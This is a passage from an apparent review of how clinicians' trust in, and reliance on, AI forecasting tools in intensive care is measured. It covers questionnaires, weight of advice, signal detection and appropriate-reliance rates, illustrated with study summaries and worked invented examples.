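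The patients for whom there was no warning also provide evidence. Among 200 patients who each seem to have a 5% risk, a working tool would on average warn about 27 and give no warning for the other 173. Each warning multiplies the odds that the tool works by 13.5/20, or 0.675, because a working tool warns about 13.5% of such patients and a useless one about 20%. Each patient without a warning multiplies the odds by 86.5/80, or 1.08125. Starting from even odds, the doctor gets

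0.675²⁷ × 1.08125¹⁷³ ≈ 18

which is a 95% chance that the tool works, even if the doctor never learns what happened to any of the patients. A doctor who remembered only the 27 surprising warnings would be almost certain that it did not. Since warnings are much more memorable than their absence, this could be one reason staff lose faith in tools that work.

The result depends on the invented figures. A surprising warning lowers trust here because a useless tool would warn more often than a working one about patients who seem well. If the useless tool rarely gave warnings, a surprising warning would raise trust.

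### What a tool adds if staff accept only what they agree with

A tool that staff heed only when they agree with it can still be useful. In the example, agreement raised the estimated risk from 50% to 77%, which could persuade a hesitant doctor to start treatment. Ignoring the tool when it disagrees does the most harm to patients whom staff wrongly believe to be safe. There are many such patients when doctors are as optimistic as the Oxford staff were about long hospital stays. Doctors as accurate as the confident physicians in Philadelphia would misjudge only a few, but those few may be the ones who most need a warning.

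This view is hard to distinguish from the view that trust follows accuracy. If clinicians are usually right, accurate forecasts will usually match their expectations, and both views predict that staff will accept them. Experiments with deliberately unsafe advice don't distinguish the two views either, because that advice is both wrong and unexpected. A better test would use correct forecasts that contradict the clinician's opinion. If staff who know that the tool is accurate still don't check the patient after such a forecast, matching their expectations matters more to them than accuracy.

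Agreement is also weaker evidence when the tool and the clinician have not reached their conclusions independently, as when nurses' charting raises the CONCERN score. In the Dutch survey, 91% of physicians were willing to look at the prediction before deciding on a discharge. If they looked before forming their own opinion, the prediction might sway them toward agreement. If they first wrote down their own estimate, which would take a few seconds, the hospital could see how often the tool changed their minds and whether those changes made their estimates more accurate.

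## How studies measure trust, and whether the measures agree

Researchers can measure a forecast's influence by comparing a clinician's estimates before and after seeing it. They also use questionnaires, interviews, eye tracking, software logs and hypothetical choices between tools. Some of these methods measure trust and others measure reliance. Most of the evidence about the methods comes from outside intensive care, but two experiments with intensive care doctors compared what the doctors said with what they did.

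### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that 57 of them measured trust and that 41 of those used self-report. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found almost the same proportion across a wider range of fields, with 24 of 33 studies relying mainly on self-report.

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers reverse the ratings of the unfavourable statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6. They then average all 12 ratings.

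*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale online with about 900 Americans, who read short stories about AI systems. Average trust in a medical diagnosis app was 4.66 when participants read that it had worked well before and 2.66 when they read that it had worked badly. The scale can evidently detect a large difference in performance, at least when people read about it.

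People with higher scores were also much more likely to say that they would follow the system's advice. However, "I would follow the system's recommendation" is very similar to "I can trust the system", and participants rated both in the same sitting, without receiving any advice. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always do what they intend, and recommend measuring behaviour too.

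They also tested a version with only three statements, about whether the system is reliable and whether the person is confident in it and can trust it. The short version separated good systems from bad ones at least as well as the full scale. This could be useful in intensive care, where a nurse might answer three questions after a warning but is unlikely to answer 12. One of the statements they dropped, "I am familiar with the system", fitted poorly with the others, presumably because people can be very familiar with a bad tool.

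Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, based on the framework that the CONCERN researchers used, covers five parts of trust: understandability, technical competence, reliability, faith and personal attachment. Two studies shortened it in different ways, so their trust scores measure different things. *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust* (Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, 2024) used 14 statements about the first three parts. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (Rong, Castner and colleagues, 2022) used one statement for each of the five parts, and measured faith by whether people would like to use such a model in future.

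These questionnaires also ask about the system as a whole, so a nurse who trusts its 15-minute forecasts but not its 12-hour forecasts can't express that in a single rating.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows what score would be right for a given tool. A score of 5.4 could be too high for one and too low for another. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a scale for robots on which people instead estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. Researchers could ask nurses a similar question about forecasts. If a nurse expected 70% of a tool's warnings to be right and only 31% were, the researchers would know the nurse trusted the tool too much.

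### Interviews and thinking aloud

Doctors can give a tool the same low trust rating for different reasons. One may think its warnings are wrong, while another finds them right but too late. An interviewer can ask for the reason, but people may misremember why they made a decision, or soften their criticism when the interviewer helped to build the tool.

Sivaraman and colleagues asked clinicians to think aloud while they decided, which reduces errors of recall. But talking may make people more deliberate than usual, and a doctor can't easily think aloud while treating a collapsing patient.

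Combining methods can prevent misinterpretation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested software that forecasts patients' care needs and staff absences over the next 30 days. Nurses and shift planners thought aloud, wore eye-tracking glasses and answered questionnaires. They often misread the range of uncertainty around a forecast, and seeing it made them less confident in their decisions. They liked the explanations that came with the software's advice, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice. If the researchers had used only a questionnaire about confidence and liking, they might have mistaken the misreading for distrust and expected the explanations to increase use of the advice.

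### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the tool's output. Another measure, the switching rate, is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found each measure in eight of them. The participants in 20 of the studies were lay people or online workers, so the methods have had little testing with experts.

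Agreement can be high because clinicians follow the tool or because they would have made the same decision anyway. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool was right. In Rong and colleagues' study, which was not in intensive care, five hospital professionals each looked at six chest X-rays and agreed with 46.4% of a model's diagnoses. The participants did not know that the model had correctly diagnosed 74% of its test images. They may have trusted it too little, or they may have seen several of its mistakes and correctly rejected them. Their average trust score on a questionnaire was 3.2 out of 5, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

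To measure switching, researchers have to record what clinicians decide before they see the AI's advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that physicians in a simulated ICU changed their dose of fluid or blood-pressure drug in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing an AI recommendation. They might have changed some of those doses without the recommendation, and a comparison group that chose twice without advice would show how often that happens.

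Asking clinicians for an initial decision may also change how they respond to the advice that follows. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the few methods that have improved reliance. Clinicians who must commit to an answer first may therefore seem more careful in an experiment than they are on a ward, where the forecast appears on the screen without that step.

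### Weight of advice

When the forecast is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves a clinician's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% risk of septic shock, sees a forecast of 60% and revises the estimate to 30%. The doctor has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points towards the forecast, which gives a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the forecast, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

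An average weight of 0.25 might mean that every doctor moved a quarter of the way toward the forecast, or that one in four adopted it and the rest ignored it. The measure can also give extreme values when the doctor's first estimate is close to the tool's. A doctor who starts at 58%, sees a forecast of 60% and ends at 65% gets a weight of 3.5. If both start at 60%, the formula divides by zero. Researchers often have to exclude such cases or cap their weights, which can affect the result.

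A large weight may also make no practical difference. If treatment makes sense above a 20% risk, as in the earlier invented example, the doctor who raises an estimate from 20% to 30% gains a reason to treat. Another doctor who goes from 30% to 45% after the same forecast has a weight of 0.5, twice the first doctor's, but already had a reason to treat. Researchers therefore need to record what doctors do as well as what they estimate.

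### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

Clinicians should follow a tool when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Signal detection theory separates how well they can tell right predictions from wrong ones and how readily they accept predictions in general.

Suppose clinician A accepts 80% of a tool's correct outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. The calculation first converts each share to a *z* value, which is its position on a bell curve in standard deviations from the middle. For 80% this is 0.84, and for 40% it is −0.25. The ability to discriminate, called *d′*, is the difference between them:

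*d′* = 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.1

The tendency to accept, called the criterion or *c*, is minus half their sum:

*c* = −½ × (0.84 − 0.25) ≈ −0.3

A *d′* of zero means someone can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting outputs, and a positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting them. Clinician B is equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones but more sceptical.

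| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 20% |
| *d′* | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| *c* | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Agreement rate if the tool is right 70% of the time | 68% | 48% |

The agreement rates differ by 20 percentage points, although neither clinician is better at spotting errors. Agreement can also rise without any change in attitude. If the tool improved from being right 50% of the time to 90%, A's agreement rate would rise from 60% to 76% even if A judged each output as before. A researcher who looked only at agreement could wrongly conclude that A trusted the tool more.

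Signal detection analysis requires many decisions, including many about wrong outputs. If a clinician accepted four of ten wrong outputs, their true rate of accepting wrong outputs could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

A "wrong" forecast is also hard to define. If a tool predicts a 31% risk and the patient stays well, the tool has not necessarily made a mistake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It measures separately what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely and what they lose by failing to tell situations apart. For forecasts, researchers could ask whether checking or treating the patient was the best choice given the risk, regardless of what happened afterwards.

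### Appropriate reliance as two rates

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance only in cases where the person's first answer differs from the tool's. They calculate two rates:

- Switching when wrong: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the tool was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Standing firm when right: of the cases where the person was right at first and the tool was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

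*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains why to leave out cases where the person's first answer already matches the tool's. In these cases, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool or on their own judgement.

In this invented example, a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients.

| First answer | Tool | Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | Keeps the answer |
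| Wrong | Right | 22 | Switches in 11, keeps the wrong answer in 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Stands firm in 9, switches in 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps the answer |

The doctor changes a wrong answer in 11 of 22 cases (50%) and keeps a right one in 9 of 12 (75%). The final answers agree with the tool in 80 cases, but the doctor had already chosen the same answer in 66 of them.

The two rates also give different estimates of overreliance. Many studies count every final answer that matches a wrong output as overreliance, which here would be 11 of 20, or 55%. The doctor switched to the wrong answer after seeing the tool's output in only three of those 11 cases. In the other eight, the doctor had made the same mistake without the tool, though seeing it confirmed may make the doctor less likely to catch it later.

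Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only if the person and the tool together do better than either alone. The doctor in the example improves from 70% to 78% correct with the tool, but the tool alone gets 80%, so the doctor's reliance would not count as appropriate. That seems a strict standard for a hospital, where an improvement of eight percentage points could matter a great deal to patients.

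In their own experiment, the researchers paid 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI misjudged half of them.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when wrong | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Stood firm when right | 71.9% | 69.5% |
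| Stated trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Explanations that highlighted words made people more willing to accept correct advice, although the result was only just statistically significant. Their stated trust hardly changed, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference.

### Gaze and usage logs

Eye tracking records what clinicians look at before they decide. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians wore eye trackers in a simulated ICU while they assessed six patients with sepsis. They could read the patient's data and examine a mannequin, and an experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked them for a prescription. The researchers used both safe and unsafe AI recommendations. In a pilot test of the cases, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safety ratings.

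Eye tracking is probably the most direct measure of verification, since it shows whether a doctor looked at the monitor or chart after seeing the software's output. But a long look at an explanation could mean interest, doubt or confusion, and the doctor may ignore what they read. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* describes eye tracking as fairly mature in radiology, where the doctor mostly looks at one image. An ICU doctor's attention instead moves between the patient, several screens and other people.

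Usage logs record what staff do in the hospital's software, such as opening an alert, dismissing it or ordering a test. They cover thousands of real decisions and don't interrupt anyone. But a log would record a rejection if a nurse dismissed an alert to clear the screen and then went straight to the patient. A doctor may open every alert only because hospital rules require it.

Logs can also make a tool seem responsible for treatment that staff had already planned. Suppose staff order antibiotics within an hour of 40% of sepsis warnings. If they also do so for 35% of similar patients while the software records warnings without showing them, the displayed warnings probably account for only five of those 40 percentage points. A hospital can measure the 35% only if it hides the warnings for a period or for some patients.

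### Choices between imaginary tools

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe two imaginary tools and ask participants which they would prefer, then repeat this with other pairs. The tools might differ in accuracy, time horizon and whether they explain their warnings. Researchers then use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choices.

Suppose it finds that raising the share of correct warnings from 20% to 40% adds 1.2 to a tool's value, lengthening the horizon from one hour to 12 subtracts 0.4, and an explanation adds 0.4. Without an explanation, the more accurate 12-hour tool is worth 0.8 more than the less accurate one-hour tool. In the usual model, the share of people who would choose it is

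*e*^0.8 ÷ (*e*^0.8 + 1) ≈ 69%

This method can show how much accuracy clinicians would give up for an earlier warning, and at least one such experiment has included the time horizon. However, how important a feature appears depends on the range of values researchers choose for it. Here, accuracy accounts for 1.2 of the total 2.0, or 60%. If the tools' accuracy had varied only from 20% to 25%, and each percentage point had been worth the same, accuracy's share would have been 27%.

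In studies where people choose between descriptions of health care AI tools, effectiveness often matters most to them, but many participants have been members of the public. The descriptions also state each tool's accuracy, which ICU staff rarely know. A doctor who prefers one tool to another might still ignore its warnings.

### What intensive care doctors said and did

Katzburg and colleagues compared physicians' stated trust in a simulated prediction system with their agreement with its predictions. The participants were 47 critical care physicians from five Israeli hospitals. In each of three cases, they looked through charts of the patient's measurements, requested a prediction of whether the patient had bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and said whether they agreed with it. All the predictions were accurate, but the physicians weren't told this.

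The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of three versions of the screen. The first showed a table of the ten measurements that mattered most to the algorithm, many of which doctors seldom use. The second showed the measurements that doctors usually check, with their normal ranges. The third also showed these measurements, but the physicians had to type in the patient's current values themselves. Afterwards, the physicians answered the trust questionnaire and rated how relevant the information was and how interactive the system felt.

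Physicians' agreement with the predictions did not differ between the versions, but those who saw the algorithm's own measurements reported less trust in the system (*p* = 0.05), particularly in its technical competence. Physicians who found the information more relevant or the system more interactive reported more trust (*p* < 0.001 for both). Having to type in the values did not raise trust, perhaps because it was tedious.

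The study detected an effect of the screen on what physicians felt but not on what they did, though it could have missed quite a large change in behaviour. Each version had only 15 or 16 users, who made three decisions each. If 70% of decisions in one group agreed with the system, the study would usually have missed a difference of less than about 20 percentage points in another group. The researchers also didn't record what physicians thought before seeing the prediction, so they couldn't separate those who followed it from those who already expected bacteraemia. Because every prediction was accurate, the study could not measure overreliance.

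The questionnaire ratings of relevance, interactivity and trustworthiness were strongly linked, but this doesn't show that one caused another. A physician who liked the system would probably rate it highly on all three. One result hinted that opinions and behaviour were connected. Physicians who agreed with all three predictions rated the information as more relevant than those who agreed with none, though this comparison involved few people and was only just significant.

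In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, each doctor saw the medical data alone or with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the doses recommended by the AI Clinician, or those recommended doses and the five measurements that best explained them. The AI Clinician gave treatment advice rather than a forecast.

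The researchers compared doctors who saw different information about the same patient, instead of asking each doctor for an initial dose. This design avoids making doctors commit to an answer first, but it can't show whether any particular doctor changed their mind.

| Information added to the patient's data | Average difference in fluid dose | *p* value |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml an hour | 0.872 |
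| AI recommendation | 90 ml an hour | 0.002 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 ml an hour | 0.007 |

The AI's advice influenced the doctors, and explaining the advice made no clear difference. The results for the blood-pressure drug were similar. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers counted differences in either direction as positive. Doctors' doses vary so much that even adding meaningless information would produce a sizeable average difference, and the 70 ml difference for other doctors' doses was indistinguishable from chance. The AI therefore probably changed the fluid dose by much less than 90 ml an hour.

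The doctors gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness, averaging 1.97 among senior doctors and 2.22 among the others on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained recommendations. Their attitude to AI before the experiment accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how far their doses were from the AI's. They also thought they would be fairly unlikely to use such a system, with average ratings of 2.16 and 2.55 out of 5, although it had just influenced their prescriptions.

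Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may be a poor way to judge explanations. Their results are good evidence of that for the kind of explanation and decision they studied, but weaker evidence that self-reports are a poor way to measure trust, because a doctor can find an explanation useless and still trust the recommendation.

### How closely trust and behaviour are related

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation in general and found that the average correlation between how much people trusted it and how much they depended on it was quite low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger relationship in an experiment outside intensive care. People's stated reliance on an AI system had a moderate correlation (0.425) with how often they followed its advice, which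 leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

Trust and reliance can also change by different amounts. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice that involved risk or conflicting information. In one experiment, people's trust ratings fell more than their reliance did after they saw the AI make mistakes. In another, describing a decision as risky affected stated trust more than behaviour.

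Fike and colleagues argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust instead of as much trust as possible. That seems sensible, but the evidence is limited. Only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors, and four of the others did not directly measure behaviour after an error or disagreement. A one-point fall on a questionnaire is also hard to compare with a fall of ten percentage points in agreement. People might lose some trust in a tool and still reasonably follow it because it remains better than their own guess.

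A low correlation can also arise because researchers measure behaviour too crudely. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. The full trust questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.94 in McGrath and colleagues' studies. If agreement over three cases had a reliability of 0.3, an invented but plausible figure, even a perfect relationship between the two measures would produce a correlation of only 0.53. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.27.

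Trust and response may also be weakly correlated between clinicians but strongly related within each one. Suppose a nurse on a quiet unit responds to 60% of the warnings she rates 3 for trust and 80% of those she rates 5. A nurse on a busy unit responds to 40% of the warnings he rates 5 and 60% of those he rates 7. Both respond more often to warnings they trust more. But a researcher who compares only their averages will find that the nurse who trusts the tool more responds less often.

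To find such a pattern, researchers have to measure trust and behaviour repeatedly in the same people. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) did this outside intensive care in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 written cases each. For each case, they measured trust with three questions and recorded whether the participant accepted the recommendation. This produced up to 1,428 pairs of trust ratings and decisions, compared with one trust score per physician in Katzburg and colleagues' study.

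### Which measures could detect an effect of the time horizon

Some measures can show whether clinicians treat a 12-hour forecast differently from a one-hour forecast, but none is enough alone.

| Measure | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Whether clinicians say they trust longer forecasts less | They must rate each horizon separately |
| Interview or thinking aloud | Why they prefer one horizon | Few participants, and their account may be wrong |
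| Agreement rate | Very little without a first answer | Clinicians may simply share the tool's view more often at one horizon |
| Weight of advice | How far a forecast moves their estimate at each horizon | The first estimate must cover the same period as the forecast |
| *d′*, or the two rates of appropriate reliance | Whether they spot errors equally well at each horizon | Needs many right and wrong outputs at every horizon |
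| Gaze | Whether they check the patient's data more | A long look has several possible meanings |
| Usage logs | Whether staff respond differently in real work | Accuracy, workload and hospital rules may differ too |
| Discrete choice experiment | How much accuracy they would give up for more time | The tools and decisions are imaginary |

The main problem is that longer forecasts are usually less accurate. Suppose a doctor estimates a 20% risk, sees a forecast of 60%, and moves to 40% when the forecast covers the next hour but only to 30% when it covers the next day. The doctor has given the hourly forecast a weight of 0.5 and the daily forecast a weight of 0.25. The difference is due to the horizon if both forecasts are equally accurate, but the smaller weight may be right if the daily forecast is much less accurate.

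A good experiment would therefore include forecasts at several horizons, such as one, six and 24 hours, with known accuracy at each. The researchers would vary accuracy separately from horizon, so that some 24-hour forecasts were as accurate as the one-hour ones. For each case, a clinician would estimate the patient's risk over the forecast period, see the forecast, revise the estimate and choose an action. The possible actions should include closer monitoring and preparing a drug, as well as treatment, because a clinician may believe a 24-hour forecast but see no reason to treat yet.

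Such an experiment needs far more decisions than most studies have collected. Katzburg and colleagues, for example, had 141 in total. A good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of warnings that clinicians act on would require roughly 390 decisions at each horizon, which could come from 33 clinicians each judging 12 cases per horizon. More would be needed if each clinician tended to respond the same way every time, although comparing each clinician's responses across horizons would offset some of that increase.

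### What would settle whether stated trust predicts action

The same experiment could test whether trust ratings predict behaviour if clinicians also rated their trust in each forecast before choosing an action. Researchers would compare cases in which the patient's risk, the clinician's first estimate and the forecast were similar. The rating would be a useful predictor if clinicians acted on 60% of the forecasts they trusted most and 40% of those they trusted least, but not if the shares were almost equal over several hundred decisions. The test should include many cases where the clinician and the tool disagree, since trust can make little difference when the clinician would have taken the same action anyway.

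Even if trust ratings predicted how often clinicians act on warnings, that would not prove that trust caused them to act. To show that, researchers would need to change trust without changing the forecast or the evidence about the patient, for example by telling a randomly chosen group of clinicians about a colleague's good experience with the tool. If those clinicians then rated their trust higher and acted on a larger share of warnings, trust would be the likely cause. Researchers would also have to repeat the test on a working unit, where other patients compete for clinicians' attention.

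## Whether clinicians rely more on predictions that are more accurate

Clinicians can learn about a tool's accuracy by being told how often it is right, by watching it succeed and fail, or by noticing that a particular output looks wrong. Each may affect reliance differently. A nurse who has read that 31% of a tool's warnings are correct might respond to all of them at first, then ignore them after a run of false alarms, without ever being able to tell which warnings are false.

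Researchers have tested all three, but rarely with intensive care forecasts. The experiments on stated accuracy and on experience mostly recruited members of the public, and the most realistic experiment with intensive care doctors gave them treatment advice rather than forecasts.

### Being told how accurate a tool is

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) is the best-known early experiment on how a model's stated accuracy affects trust. It asked 1,994 American online workers to predict whether people on a speed date would want to see their partner again. Each worker made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some workers read nothing about the model's accuracy, and others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions,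 but the stated figure affected how often workers switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted the model.

People may respond to a stated accuracy figure without thinking much about what it means. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, gave people a model to help them detect deception. Participants trusted the model more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy.

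*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) argues that hospitals give physicians the wrong kind of accuracy figure. It cites an experiment with 272 people in which stating a system's overall accuracy "did not improve decisions at all", whereas stating its accuracy on similar past cases did. However, according to the original report, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), the participants were American adults recruited online, not as clinicians, and they predicted whether other people earned more than $80,000 a year.

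Each participant made 40 predictions after ten practice ones. One group had no AI. The other four saw an AI's prediction, each with different information about the AI's performance. To estimate how accurate the AI was on similar cases, the researchers trained a second model on the AI's mistakes. This model sorted cases into groups and calculated how often the AI had been right in each.

The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose these errors so that the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were misleadingly high in half of them. The last three columns show the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to those who saw only its prediction.

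| What participants saw | Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong, low confidence | AI wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

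Learning the AI's overall accuracy made people follow it somewhat more, apparently by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Seeing the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases helped people tell many of the right predictions from the wrong ones, but also made them more likely to follow a wrong prediction when the figure was misleadingly high. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases were more likely to follow it than people who saw only the prediction. They did slightly better than people who saw the AI's confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. Gurney and colleagues nevertheless describe accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

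There are two more reasons not to dismiss overall accuracy. First, participants scored 78% without help and the AI was right 80% of the time, so following it blindly would have gained them only two points. Knowing the overall accuracy could matter much more to a nurse whose tool is far better or far worse than her own judgement. Second, Behzad and colleagues compared each group's score only with that of the group that had no AI. The group that saw overall accuracy and the group that saw accuracy on similar cases differed by 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

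Clinicians have good reason to want an accuracy figure for patients similar to their own. The sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues tested was much less accurate in ICUs than in emergency departments, and an average over the whole hospital would hide this difference. But a narrow group, such as patients on a ventilator after heart surgery, may contain too few past cases for a reliable figure.

Showing the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is justified, and users may not notice when it isn't. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that only 26% of people who used an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Users of the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for users of an AI with well-calibrated confidence. The same could happen in a hospital like the one Ismukhamedova and colleagues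 studied, where they found that predicted risks of death were much too high for the patients at highest risk.

A hospital could instead hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) questions the common assumption that people will then decide just as they would without the AI. A nurse who sees no forecast might, for example, conclude that the patient is safe.

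Even people who understand an accuracy figure may make poor use of it. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made the figure easier to understand, but that understanding it better did not necessarily lead people to rely on the AI more appropriately. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants read that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was also right about 76% of the time on those questions, they would have done far better by always following it. Only about 27 people took part, judging by the published statistics.

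Doctors may be equally reluctant. In *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation*, a study of an irregular heart rhythm, cardiologists tended to trust their own experience when a model disagreed with them. The researchers suspect that knowing the model was more accurate was not enough to change the cardiologists' minds. They were judging a condition that patients already had, so this too is evidence about diagnosis rather than forecasting.

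The direct evidence from critical care comes from interviews with only five clinicians. In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) interviewed them at a children's hospital about a model, not yet in use there, that forecasts the risk of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes. The clinicians looked at three hand-drawn graphs of a patient's risk over time, each showing the model's uncertainty differently.

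Showing the uncertainty made the clinicians trust an individual score more, but it did not affect their trust in the trend or how useful they thought the forecast was. All five said they would reassess a patient whose predicted risk was rising, however uncertain the score. One said that even if you distrusted the output, "you'd still check in more frequently". Checking more often is reasonable when a check takes little time and the patient's heart could stop within minutes.

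The clinicians cared more about why a forecast was uncertain than about how uncertain it was. Four of the five would give it less weight if they knew of a problem with the data, such as a sensor that had fallen off the patient. A nurse can do something about a loose sensor, but all she can do about a wide band on a graph is be careful. All five also distrusted the version of the graph that showed uncertainty by varying the colour, because it reminded them of a faulty monitor.

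### Watching a tool succeed and fail

People's experience with a tool can affect their trust more than what they have read about it. Halfway through the speed-dating experiment, Yin and colleagues told each worker how often the model had been right so far, which was 80% of the time for everyone. The accuracy figure that workers had read at the start still affected their trust, but less than before. In a second experiment, the model was right only 55% of the time in the first half, and the original figure then had little or no effect. In a third experiment, the accuracy people observed affected their trust whatever figure they had read.

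The workers also seemed to compare the model's performance with their own. They generally trusted it more after learning that it had outperformed them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. Yin and colleagues found no effect from a ten-cent bonus for each correct prediction, but they warn that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently.

Those workers saw a single summary of the model's performance, whereas ICU staff learn about a tool one warning at a time. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how trust changes from one output to the next. Their 75 participants, whose average age was 23, did a memory task unrelated to patient care. They looked at 150 pictures, then saw 40 pairs and chose which picture in each pair they had seen before. After each choice, each person saw advice from a computer that was right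 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They then made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100.

| First choice | Computer's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
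| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. Even so, trust was higher for more accurate computers by the end of the session. Final ratings averaged 57 for the computer that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one that was right 80% of the time and 82 for the one that was right 90% of the time. These ratings measure only trust, and the published results do not include a comparison of how often each group followed the advice.

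If right advice adds about 1.5 points and wrong advice takes away about 4.2, trust holds steady only when the advice is right about 74% of the time:

1.5 × *p* = 4.2 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 4.2 ÷ 5.7 ≈ 74%

Few of the warning systems described earlier come close to that. The invented short-horizon tool was right in 31% of its warnings, so by these figures trust in it would fall by an average of 2.4 points per warning. But it was right in about 90% of all patient-periods, because it correctly gave no warning in most of them. Someone who counted those periods as successes would gain almost a point of trust each time. A nurse's trust in such a tool could therefore depend on whether she notices when it correctly gives no warning.

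These numbers come from a memory task and can't be assumed to hold on a ward. A nurse might not consider a false alarm a failure if the patient was worth checking anyway, a view held by some clinicians who used CONCERN. Nurses also often can't tell whether a warning was right, especially once the patient has been treated. But the basic pattern appears in health care too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which trust fell sharply after people saw a tool make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected.

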